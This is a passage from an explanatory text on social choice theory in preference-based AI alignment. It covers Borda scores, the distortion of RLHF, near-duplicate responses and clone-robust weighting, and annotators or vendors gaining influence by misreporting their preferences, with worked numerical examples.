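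If y has a higher average utility than y′ and both have the same kind of noise, y has the higher Borda score, because it beats any third response at least as often as y′ does and beats y′ more than half the time.

The Pell Grant example violates the theorem's assumption because the value of the grant information varies from −1 to 50, while leaving it out is always worth 0. The assumption seems reasonable for lapses of attention but much less so for real conflicts of interest, where some responses divide people far more than others.

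It isn't enough for the majority to side with average utility in every comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time, and b beats c 90% of the time, so the majority in each pair prefers the response with the higher average utility. But b has the highest Borda score, with less than half of a's average utility. The 60% who like a get a utility of 10 from it, which counts no more than a utility of 3.1 would.

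### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility can be lost when choices are noisy. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))). The training method gets unlimited anonymous comparisons between responses drawn independently from μ. Its *distortion* is the worst case, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 3 means that the method may achieve only a third of the best achievable average utility.

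The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many responses. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and win rate both choose the Borda winner. The distortion of this choice is at most D², and at least about η when η is large.

The table gives the bounds for three levels of reliability, measured by how often a person picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0.

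| Reliability | η | Best possible distortion | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 3.15 | 5.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 5.15 | 11.97 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because their choices reveal less about strength. If people never made mistakes, Borda's distortion would be infinite.

The limit on all methods comes from a population whose data look like complete indifference. At 99% reliability, suppose 2.3% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The remaining 97.7% give the special response 0 and every other response 0.01. Every preference probability is then 1/2, so no method can identify the special response from the data, even though its average utility is 0.023, or 2.34 times the others' 0.0098. Each minority member's preference is 100 times as strong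 as a majority member's but shifts the preference probability only about 43 times as much, because the logistic function levels off.

The upper bound for Borda has a short proof. Write U(y) for average utility, and let k = σ(η) − 1/2. By bounding the logistic function with straight lines, Gölz and colleagues show that

k · U(y) − (η/4) · U(y′) ≤ P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) · U(y) − k · U(y′).

The ratio of η/4 to k is D. Here ŷ is the Borda winner, y* is the response with the highest average utility, and U(μ) is the opponents' average utility.

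1. The average Borda score is 1/2, so ŷ scores at least 1/2. The right-hand inequality then gives U(μ) ≤ D · U(ŷ).
2. ŷ also scores at least as high as y*. Applying the right-hand inequality to ŷ and the left-hand one to y* gives U(y*) ≤ D · U(ŷ) + (D − 1) · U(μ).
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives U(y*) ≤ D² · U(ŷ).

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy beats or ties with the best one directly, so one use of the right-hand inequality is enough, and Nash learning loses only one factor of D. It therefore achieves the best possible distortion.

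Borda does worse because its winner may be good only at beating the opponents in μ. At 99% reliability, suppose there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and nearly all opponents in μ are *b*. For 2.3% of people, the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.57, 1 and 0. For another 1.8%, they are 1, 0 and 0.01. Everyone else gives *c* slightly more than 0.01 and the others 0. Then *a* ties with *b*, while *c* narrowly beats *b* and has the highest Borda score, even though *a*'s average utility is about 3.1 times *c*'s.

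These are worst cases, and a developer is unlikely to encounter such a population. Researchers still disagree about how pessimistic to be. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

However, limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 understates the problem of severe harm. In the missed-dose example, utilities in the severe case range from −100 to 10. If η is 1 per point, rescaling this range to 0–1 gives η = 110 and D = 55. The guarantee is therefore weakest when a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

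### Much larger losses with a KL constraint

Limiting divergence from π_ref can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially in η. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population like the one below, which has η = 10.

| | Excellent response | Decent response | Niche response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.95% of people | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.05% of people | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average utility** | 0.9995 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |

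Nearly all opponents in the data are the excellent response. The niche and decent responses almost always lose to it, but the niche response wins 0.050% of the time and the decent one 0.035%. The tiny minority's enthusiasm adds more to the niche response's win rate than the majority's mild preference adds to the decent one's, so the niche response gets a higher Borda score and fitted reward.

This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose the excellent response. But suppose the starting model almost never gives that response and splits its answers evenly between the other two. The KL limit then lets the policy shift from one of these to the other, but not give the excellent response often. RLHF chooses the niche response almost every time, although the decent one would give about 220 times the average utility. Without the KL limit, the ratio could be at most D², or about 25.

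The theorem uses a fixed KL budget, but under an ordinary KL penalty, RLHF and win-rate optimization behave differently in the example. Suppose the starting model never gives the excellent response. The niche response's fitted reward is 0.35 higher than the decent one's, so at τ = 0.1 the RLHF policy gives the niche response 97% of the time, and average utility falls from 0.050 to 0.003. The two responses' Borda scores differ by only 0.00015, so the win-rate objective leaves the policy almost unchanged. It would lower utility as much only at a τ of about 0.00004. The gap is larger in fitted reward because the logit magnifies small differences between probabilities near 0, which is where the misleading information is in this example.

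The example also depends on opponents that the starting model almost never produces. If the opponents came from the starting model, the decent response would be compared directly with the niche one and win 73% of the time. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when μ = π_ref. They prove that the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any η when the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws. They suggest that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

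### Using disagreement as a warning sign

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions of distributional preference learning, their method of learning a range of utilities for each response. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean m(y) and a standard deviation s(y) for each response and predicts

P(y ≻ y′) = Φ((m(y) − m(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced utility levels. Training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices, as it does for an ordinary reward model. If a response sometimes wins and sometimes loses against similar opponents, the model can explain this with a large spread.

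The table compares both versions in the case study on helpfulness and harmlessness. As before, the risk-averse models score each response by the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
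| Ten levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Of the 187 pairs of responses in the test, the best model preferred the harmful response in 25, and the standard model did so in 47. Sampling error on each rate is about 3 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both new models did worse than the standard one until the researchers made them risk-averse.

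The two criteria conflict more sharply in the training data than in the original HH-RLHF dataset. In the original, most harmlessness prompts are attempts to provoke bad behavior, while most helpfulness prompts are ordinary requests, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. This also added noise, since GPT-3.5's labels matched the human labels only 63% of the time when it used the original criterion.

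The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness did show up in the models' estimates. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in utility is explained by the response rather than by hidden context. For the version that estimates a mean and standard deviation, the share was 89% with helpfulness data alone, 77% with harmlessness data alone, and 53% with both.

But a wide range of utilities indicates disagreement, not severity. In the missed-dose example with error-free choices, the mild and severe cases produce the same comparisons, so this method would learn the same ranges for both. Risk aversion worked in the case study because the harmful responses were also the divisive ones. In the Pell Grant example, the divisive response helps most on average, and a risk-averse model might well avoid it.

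### The case for ignoring strength

The main argument for ignoring strength of preference is that doing so limits one person's influence. Each annotator contributes a percentile between 0 and 1, so one annotator in 1,000 can change a Borda score by at most 0.001. Average utility has no such limit. In the mild version of the missed-dose example, A beats B by 7.6 to 6. If one person in 1,000 reported a utility of −10,000 for A, A's average would fall by about 10 and B would win.

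The claim might be sincere. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though the Pell Grant example shows what can go wrong if a developer ignores them. There is also no obvious way to check whether one person's 10 means the same as another's. Converting utilities to percentiles puts everyone on the same scale, much like giving each person one vote.

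Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make the argument about exaggeration precise. They study mechanisms that combine people's reported preferences into a model that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One mechanism reduces each report to a vote for one action in each choice. Under their assumptions, nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting, because exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't change the vote.

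This supports Borda only partly. With more than two responses, an annotator can still gain by lying about the order, as the section on misreporting explains. But Borda does prevent annotators from gaining unlimited influence by claiming ever stronger preferences.

Average utility isn't clearly the right target either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. If these are the only two responses, their Borda scores are also equal.

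Wojtowicz and colleagues also develop an objective that maximizes average utility subject to a limit on how much the model may harm any person or group. This seems closer to how people usually think about severe harm than either averaging or counting votes. In the missed-dose example, a limit on harm to the 40% group could rule out A in the severe case and allow it in the mild one. But this objective requires separate estimates of each person's or group's utilities, which pooled anonymous comparisons don't provide. It probably also brings back the incentive to exaggerate, since a large enough claim of harm could block a response.

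### Graded labels and severity weights

Developers can collect some information about strength of preference by asking annotators how much better one response is than the other. Suppose the label G is 1 if y is much better than y′, 0.8 if it is better and 0.6 if it is slightly better, with 0.4, 0.2 and 0 if it is slightly worse, worse and much worse. IPO's original derivation still applies to these labels, because it only requires the labels for the two orders of a pair to add up to 1. The target for the log-ratio gap becomes (G − 1/2)/τ, so a slight preference gets a fifth of the target that a strong one does. The policy then maximizes the average graded label instead of the win rate.

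This would fix the missed-dose example. Suppose people call a gap of up to 2 points slightly better, a gap of up to 5 better, and anything larger much better. With 10% refusals among the opponents, the scores are:

| | A (direct) | B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild case | 0.589 | 0.471 |
| Severe case | 0.501 | 0.543 |

A now wins in the mild case and B in the severe one, matching the order by average utility.

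Graded labels are much less useful when the harm is rare. If the direct answer endangers only 5% of people, its average utility is 4.5, below B's 6. But it gets a higher graded score than B, 0.662 to 0.431, because the 5% can give no stronger label than "much better". This cap on labels also limits the effect of exaggeration, since reporting a slight preference as a strong one multiplies its effect by at most five. A wider scale would reflect severe harm better but also leave more room for exaggeration.

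Ideally, annotators would report the difference u(y) − u(y′) on a common scale, though such a scale is hard to establish. Averaging these differences over people and opponents would give y's average utility minus a constant, so the objective would rank responses by average utility regardless of the opponents.

Some evidence suggests that graded labels contain real information. In the small *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* study, people were more likely to repeat a judgment if they had first called one response much better. The strong results of *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* also suggest that numerical ratings can improve training. Methods such as *ResponseRank* (2025) aim to learn preference strength, and Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to choose can also indicate it. But better average performance is weak evidence that a method protects a small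 group from severe harm. A direct test would need prompts where a popular answer is dangerous for a few people.

Severity weights are a more direct approach. If the choice is only between A and B, B wins in the severe case when the 40% group's labels count more than 1.5 times as much as the others'. Weighting each label by the size of the utility gap would make them count 26.5 times as much. The weight has to depend on who would be harmed or which response is dangerous, because a larger weight on the whole pair would increase the influence of both groups' labels equally.

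Information about the severity of harm may have to come from outside the preference data. An annotator who compares two answers about medicine doesn't see what happens to a patient who follows them, and may not know that a double dose is dangerous. A pharmacist could supply the missing severity rating. Developers who know which labels concern harmlessness can also train a separate reward model on them and decide explicitly how much weight to give it.

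## How near-duplicate responses change the winner

A Borda score depends on how many versions of each response are among the opponents, but not on how strongly people prefer one response to another. If a developer draws opponents uniformly from a list of texts, three paraphrases of an answer count three times, even though they give people nothing new to choose from.

### Clones in voting theory

Voting theorists study this problem using the concept of *clones*. Under T. Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition, a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between any two of them. A voting rule satisfies *independence of clones* if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or, if not, which outsider wins.

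This definition depends only on rankings, so clones don't have to be similar. In the missed-dose example, every annotator ranks the cautious answer (B) and the refusal (C) next to each other, so they are clones even though they aren't near-duplicates. The win-rate objective already fails Tideman's test here, because B wins against uniform opponents but the direct answer (A) wins if the developer removes C.

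For language models, the more worrying case is the narrower one in which responses say the same thing in different words, so people have no preference between them and judge them the same way against other responses.

### Adding paraphrases to the medicine example

The table shows what happens when a developer adds such paraphrases and draws opponents uniformly from the pool.

| Pool | Refusals | S(A) | S(B) |
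|---|---|---|---|
| One text each | 33% | 0.567 | 0.633 |
| Two more versions of A | 20% | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| Three more versions of A | 17% | 0.533 | 0.517 |
| Three more versions of B | 17% | 0.583 | 0.567 |
| Three more versions of C | 67% | 0.583 | 0.817 |

B wins only if refusals make up more than 20% of the opponents. One refusal is exactly 20% of a pool of five, so A and B tie, but it is less than 20% of a pool of six, so A wins. This is true whether the extra texts are versions of A or of B. Adding three more versions of B makes B lose, because refusals, which B always beats, become a smaller share of the opponents.

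Paraphrases have a second effect if the starting model also produces them. Suppose π_ref gives each of the six texts in the fourth row the same probability. A has the highest score, but at τ = 0.1 the policy gives some version of B 77% of the time because B has four versions. A becomes more common than B only when τ is below about 0.012.

### Why sampled text has so many near-duplicates

Halpern and colleagues point out that a language model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers and styles. The same answer appears in many versions with different wording, order or length. How many versions end up in a dataset depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people like.

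Near-duplicate responses can change the winner when a developer collects a list of texts and treats each one as a separate candidate. Paraphrases don't cause this problem if every opponent is a fresh sample from one model, because the different wordings of an answer split its probability between them and the total stays the same.

Removing exact duplicates can make the problem worse. Suppose a model answers the medical question 30 times, with ten direct answers, ten cautious ones and ten refusals. The refusals use only two stock phrases, while the other 20 responses are all worded differently. Removing exact duplicates leaves 22 texts, of which only 9% are refusals, so the winner changes from B to A.

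### Flooding the pool on purpose

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, warn that duplicates can also come from deliberate manipulation. Anyone who can add responses to the pool, such as a company whose model supplies some of them, could try this.

Someone who wants y to beat y′ can help y most by adding copies of the opponent z for which P(y ≻ z) − P(y′ ≻ z) is largest, and z need not be a version of y. For example, when A leads in a pool of six, a supporter of B can add one refusal, which raises the refusals' share to 29% and puts B ahead of A again.

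Adding a slightly worse copy of a response raises the original's win rate more than adding an exact copy. Suppose a supporter of A adds a copy of A with obvious typos, which every annotator ranks just below the original. A gets a full win against this copy, instead of the half win it would get against an exact one. Adding one such copy to the original pool of three puts A ahead of B, by 0.675 to 0.575. If a supporter of B then adds a copy of B with typos, the two originals tie at 0.66.

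### Robustness to approximate clones

Tideman's criterion doesn't apply directly to reward learning, because annotators compare pairs instead of ranking every response, and the rewards of all responses matter. Procaccia and colleagues therefore propose a new criterion. They represent each response as a point in space, for example by using a language model to turn it into a list of numbers (an *embedding*), and treat nearby points as approximate clones.

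A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for every pool and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response x′ within ε of an existing response x has two results:

- x and x′ get rewards within δ of each other.
- The reward of every response already in the pool changes by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the data match the population's true preference probabilities. With fewer labels, comparisons with a near-duplicate may still be informative, so the rewards should be allowed to change.

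Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting fails this test, even with a penalty on squared rewards. The proof uses three responses and three groups of annotators. The largest group, 40% of the population, ranks them a, b, c. Another 30% rank them c, a, b, and the last 30% rank them b, c, a. Annotators sometimes make mistakes, choosing the higher-ranked of two neighboring responses 10 times out of 11.

| Average win rate | a | b | c |
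|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of c | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.470 |
| Two copies of c | 0.510 | 0.535 | 0.478 |

Fitted rewards rank responses in the same order as their Borda scores, so adding a second copy of c moves the top reward from a to b. The copy is at distance zero from the original, so no choice of ε can prevent this change. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but a copy with one adjective changed to a synonym would not be merged.

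### Weighting responses by the region they represent

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy gives each response a weight w(y), the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to y than to any other response in the pool. Points at equal distance from several responses count equally towards each. The method then minimizes

−Σ_{y,y′} w(y) w(y′) P(y ≻ y′) log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) Σ_y w(y) r(y)²,

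where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards.

The fitted rewards rank responses by Σ_{y′} w(y′) P(y ≻ y′), which is the Borda score with w in place of μ. The penalty must also be weighted, because an unweighted penalty could change this ranking. If the pool covers the space evenly, all the weights are equal and the method gives the same rewards as ordinary fitting.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones, provided that each annotator's reward changes only gradually with the distance between responses. In the proof, the maximum distance ε between a response and its copy is proportional to δ², where δ is the permitted change in rewards, so halving δ requires a copy four times as close.

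In one example, responses are points in a square with sides of length 1. Those at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the response at (1, 1), placed at (0.9, 1), lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy and the original share the remaining 0.42.

In the medicine example, suppose A, B and C each represent a third of the space. No matter how many close paraphrases of an answer a developer adds, the answer and its paraphrases have a combined weight of about a third, so B stays ahead. The result is stable, but that doesn't show that B should win. A 60% majority still prefers A, and other equally stable weights could favor A.

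### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on answers to a single request, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played the annotators:

| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

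Each of the two datasets had 1,000 comparisons. In the first, every description focused on food, art or romance, chosen at random. The second added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to about half.

The experiment used small neural networks, trained to predict rewards from embeddings of the descriptions, and averaged the results over 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, and the rewards of both topics changed noticeably. With the weighted loss, each topic's average reward stayed roughly the same. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in plots.

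The Borda score predicts the standard method's reversal. If the simulated annotators always followed their instructions, adding restaurants would lower romance's score from 0.533 to 0.500 and raise art's from 0.500 to 0.550. Food's score would rise only slightly, from 0.467 to 0.475.

The experiment is a useful demonstration, but its preferences form a majority cycle, which makes the winner easy to change. Procaccia and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably mix the topics more. Their theorem also doesn't cover the experiment, because it assumes many comparisons of every pair and each description appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar responses before training so that each group has more data.

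### Someone has to decide what counts as the same answer

The weights depend on an embedding, a measure of distance and a *reference space*, the set of possible responses whose regions the method measures. A simple version of the medicine example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the embedding is a single number for how directly a response answers the question. The refusal is at 0, the direct answer is at 1, and the reference space runs from 0 to 1.

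With the same annotator preferences, the winner depends on where the embedding puts the cautious answer and how far the reference space extends. If the cautious answer is at 0.5, the refusal represents 25% of the space and B wins. If it is at 0.3, the refusal represents 15% and A wins. Extending the reference space down to −0.2 then raises the refusal's share to 29%, and B wins again.

In the Paris experiment, the main reference space was a cube with sides of length 1 in a 1,500-dimensional embedding space. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that such a cube may include many points that don't correspond to reasonable answers. Almost none of it is close to a real description. A random point in the cube is typically more than 11 units from any given description, while no two descriptions are more than 2 units apart. The weights are therefore probably a poor measure of how much of the range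 of sensible answers each description represents. Somewhat reassuringly, the weighted method also kept romance on top with a second reference space closer to the data.

Responses separated by a small distance can also differ in important ways. "It is safe to double the dose" and "It isn't safe to double the dose" may have similar embeddings, but they give opposite advice. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that people's rewards change gradually with distance.

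This assumption also matters for deliberate flooding. The weights stop exact copies from changing the result, but they may not stop the careless copy of A that everyone ranks just below the original. If A's versions share a third of the total weight, A overtakes B once the careless copy has more than 40% of that third.

In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object that weights based on the nearest response can differ greatly between very similar responses and can change abruptly when responses shift slightly. In the square example, the near-copy gets a weight of 0.395 and the original gets 0.025.

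Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a different rule, designed mainly for combining test scores in AI benchmarks. The rule assigns one vote to every point within a chosen radius of at least one response and splits that vote equally among the responses within that radius of the point. With a radius of 0.4 in the square example, the near-copy and the original get about 0.18 each and the other two responses about 0.32 each. This rule doesn't need a reference space, but someone has to choose the radius. It doesn't stop the careless copy of A either, since an equal split already gives that copy 50% of A's weight.

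Halpern and colleagues conclude that weighting reduces the need to find duplicates but requires developers to specify when two responses count as close. That judgment can depend on medicine as much as on language. For example, if only one of two cautious answers recommends calling a pharmacist, whether they count as the same depends on how much that recommendation matters.

### When frequency is worth keeping

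An answer's frequency among the opponents can still be meaningful. If opponents come from the model that people use now, the win rate is the chance that a new response beats the one they would otherwise have received. If that model refuses a third of the time, a third of the opponents should be refusals, and giving near-duplicates less weight would measure improvement over a model that nobody uses.

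A response's frequency can also reflect its quality, and weighting responses by uniqueness can favor strange ones. Gibberish that is far from every other response may get a large weight because it represents a large region of the response space, even though good responses almost always beat it and the comparison does little to distinguish between them.

This defense is much weaker for a pooled dataset, where the number of paraphrases may depend on how many similar models contributed or which texts a filter removed. Neither reflects how often any user would have seen a response. Developers who want frequency to count should therefore choose an opponent distribution whose frequencies are meaningful and sample from it directly.

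### Near-duplicates and equilibrium methods

Methods that look for a Nash equilibrium between policies avoid part of the problem. Without a KL penalty, exact copies don't change how often the equilibrium gives each answer. But Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can change the equilibrium no matter how close they are to the original.

In the medicine example, the equilibrium gives A every time. Suppose a developer adds a new version of A that does equally well against B and C, and 50.1% of annotators prefer it to the original. The equilibrium now gives the new version every time.

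This failure is much milder than the one under win rate, because users still get the direct answer. If the original equilibrium is unique, a close enough copy can only slightly change the total probability of each answer. But if two answers were exactly tied, a copy of one that slightly beats the other could take all of the probability.

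## How annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences

Someone who wants a particular response to win can sometimes succeed by lying about their preferences among the responses already in the pool, without adding near-duplicates. In the classic lie, which voting theorists call *burying*, a voter ranks a strong rival below a weak candidate that the voter doesn't expect to win.

### Burying the cautious answer

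In the missed-dose example with uniform μ, the cautious answer (B) has a higher Borda score than the direct answer (A) only because everyone prefers B to the refusal (C). The 60% of annotators who rank A first can take that advantage away. Suppose some of them, making up a share x of all annotators, report that C beats B and are otherwise honest. Then P(B ≻ C) falls from 1 to 1 − x, and the scores are

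- S(A) = (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 1.7/3
- S(B) = (0.4 + 0.5 + 1 − x)/3 = (1.9 − x)/3
- S(C) = (0.4 + x + 0.5)/3 = (0.9 + x)/3

A overtakes B once x is above 0.2, so the lie works if just over a third of A's supporters tell it. Even if all of them tell it, C scores only 0.5, below A's 0.567.

With a KL penalty, the lie has a downside. The table uses a uniform π_ref, τ = 0.1, and the utilities of A's supporters from the earlier example about severity (10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C).

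| Share of annotators who bury B | Policy gives A | Policy gives B | Policy gives C | Average utility for A's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 65% | 2% | 7.2 |
| 20% | 47% | 47% | 6% | 7.5 |
| 30% | 52% | 38% | 10% | 7.5 |
| 60% | 56% | 15% | 29% | 6.5 |

Every false label for C makes refusals more common, so if all of A's supporters lie, they end up worse off than if none did. This harm nearly disappears at a much smaller τ, because the policy then almost always gives the top response.

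Too much lying is risky even without a penalty. If all of A's supporters bury B, the other 40% can't make B win, but they prefer C to A. If more than half of that 40% also report that C beats B, C gets the highest score. The model then refuses, although everyone prefers the cautious answer. A's supporters can prevent this by making sure that only 20–40% of all annotators lie, which takes coordination.

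### Can any method remove the incentive?

Borda reportedly replied to this objection that he meant his method only for honest men. Other voting rules need honest voters too. A rule is *strategyproof* if honest reporting always gets a voter a result at least as good as any lie would, whatever the other voters report. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that take a ranking from each voter and return a single winner without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, where one fixed voter always gets their favorite of the alternatives that can win. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured this in 1961, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in the 1970s.

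Under the Copeland rule, for instance, A wins in the medicine example and nobody can do better by lying. But the theorem guarantees that somebody can gain by lying in other cases.

More strategyproof rules are possible when rules can use chance. One strategyproof lottery draws two responses from μ, asks a random annotator which is better, and returns that one. Lying could only make the lottery return the response the annotator likes less. The lottery returns y with probability 2μ(y)S(y), so it mildly favors responses with high Borda scores. In the medicine example with uniform μ, it returns A 38% of the time, B 42% and C 20%, for a win rate of 0.54. Another strategyproof lottery, *random dictatorship*, picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favorite. It returns each response as often as annotators rank it first, which gives a win rate of 0.593 in this example, close to the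 maximum of 0.633.

Win-rate training gets closer to that maximum by amplifying small differences in score, and this amplification also makes burying worthwhile. With the utilities above, the first few lies help A's supporters only if τ is below about 0.17. With a stronger penalty, the policy would still refuse often enough that a false label for C would do them more harm than good.

### One annotator with a few pairs

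An annotator has much less control than a voter who ranks every candidate. An annotator who favors A can bury B by falsely ranking it below C, but only when asked to compare B with C. The annotator also has to know that A is among the possible responses, that B is its main rival and that C is too weak to win. Someone who sees two newly generated texts usually knows none of this.

Even an annotator who knows all this can end up worse off by lying when labels are scarce. Suppose each of the three pairs gets one label, each from a different random annotator, and the model then always gives the highest-scoring response, breaking ties at random. A supporter of A who compares B with C can expect a utility of 7.3 from answering honestly and 4.9 from lying by choosing C. If A has won both of its comparisons, the lie changes nothing. If B has beaten A and A has beaten C, the lie turns a win for B,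 with a utility of 6, into a three-way tie, with an average utility of 5.3. If C has beaten A, the lie makes C the winner.

If a single labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, as InstructGPT's labelers did, the labeler has no reason to lie about that prompt, considered alone, because an honest ranking already gives their favorite response the highest score.

A label can affect how the model responds to other prompts, though. Halpern and colleagues stress that a reward model has to generalize from a small group of evaluators to new prompts, new responses and a broader population. The most practical way to misreport is therefore probably to follow a general rule, such as always marking down cautious answers, even when the alternative is a refusal. An annotator can do this without knowing which other responses are in the pool.

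### Coordinated groups and vendors

A company that supplies annotators can coordinate them and change the labels of those who disagree with it. Suppose a vendor provides a share v of the labels on every pair, from annotators with the same mix of views as everyone else. If it replaces all of their labels with the ranking A, B, C, then A overtakes B when v is above 1/6. If it instead ranks B last, using A, C, B, it needs only a share above 1/11, or about 9%.

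Four people would be enough in a project with 40 equally active contractors, like InstructGPT's, but it would take almost 600 of HelpSteer3-Preference's 6,400 annotators. HelpSteer3-Preference also keeps only the three annotations per pair that agree most, which tends to remove a false label when one annotator lies about a pair, but not when several do.

### What strategyproof training costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies annotators who lie to influence the final policy. In its model, each of k annotators has a personal reward function, which is a weighted sum of d known features of a response. Each annotator judges n pairs of responses that someone else chose, with Bradley–Terry noise. A dishonest annotator answers as if they had different weights. The developer knows who gave each label and wants to maximize the annotators'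 average utility, not win rate.

A small example shows how a labeler can gain by lying. Labeler 1 cares only about the first of two features, and labeler 2 only about the second. One response has features (1/2, 1/2) and the other (3/4, 0). If both report honestly, the first response wins and each labeler gets 1/2. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, reporting weights (1, −1), the second response wins and labeler 1 gets 3/4. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler.

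Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that one lying labeler can reduce average utility almost to zero under a method that fits a reward for each labeler and averages them. The liar claims to care about a feature that nobody values. The example depends on exaggeration, because the liar claims a preference k − 1 times as strong as every other labeler's.

Strategyproof methods prevent such lies, but in the worst case, with k labelers, they achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof turns a voting problem into a training problem. Every response gets its own feature, and each labeler values their first and second choices at almost 1 and everything else at almost 0. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method without randomness must either follow one labeler or only ever choose between two fixed responses. Suppose it follows labeler A, and all the others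 rank A's favorite last and A's second choice first. The method returns A's favorite, which is worth almost 1 to A and almost 0 to the others, even though A's second choice is worth almost 1 to everyone. An extension of the theorem gives the same limit for methods that use randomness.

With 40 labelers, the worst case is a fortieth of what was possible. But this happens only with a very unusual population, and in the medicine example, random dictatorship lowers the win rate by only 4 points.

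### Taking the median labeler

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption: the policy can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, within fixed limits. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeler's feature weights from that labeler's comparisons alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
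3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians in that range.

If the weights were known exactly, only the sign of each median would matter, because the policy would push each feature to its upper or lower limit. A labeler who likes a feature would gain nothing by exaggerating, and claiming to dislike it could only flip the sign against their preference. The method in effect holds a majority vote on each feature, and with only two options, an honest vote already ranks the one the labeler opposes last.

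With real data, estimation errors can flip a sign, so honesty is only approximately optimal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a labeler can gain at most κ√(d/n) by lying, where κ is small if the labeler's comparisons are informative about every policy the method might choose. Average utility falls short of the optimum by at most

√(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n),

where κ* measures the same thing for the optimal policy alone, using the labeler whose data cover it worst.

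These guarantees require a lot of data. With 40 labelers, ten features and κ* = 1, the second term falls below 1 only when each labeler judges more than 16,000 pairs. Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second. The bounds are worst cases, so the method might need far less data in practice, but the March 2025 version of the paper has no experiments.

The first term also depends on the median weight approaching the average as labelers are added, which happens if people's weights are spread symmetrically but not if they are skewed. In the Pell Grant example, the median value of reading about the grant stays at −1 however many labelers there are, while the average is 9.2. The median method would therefore never mention the grant, so it can protect against labelers who misreport and still fail a minority that cares a great deal.

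### Strategyproof choices between two actions

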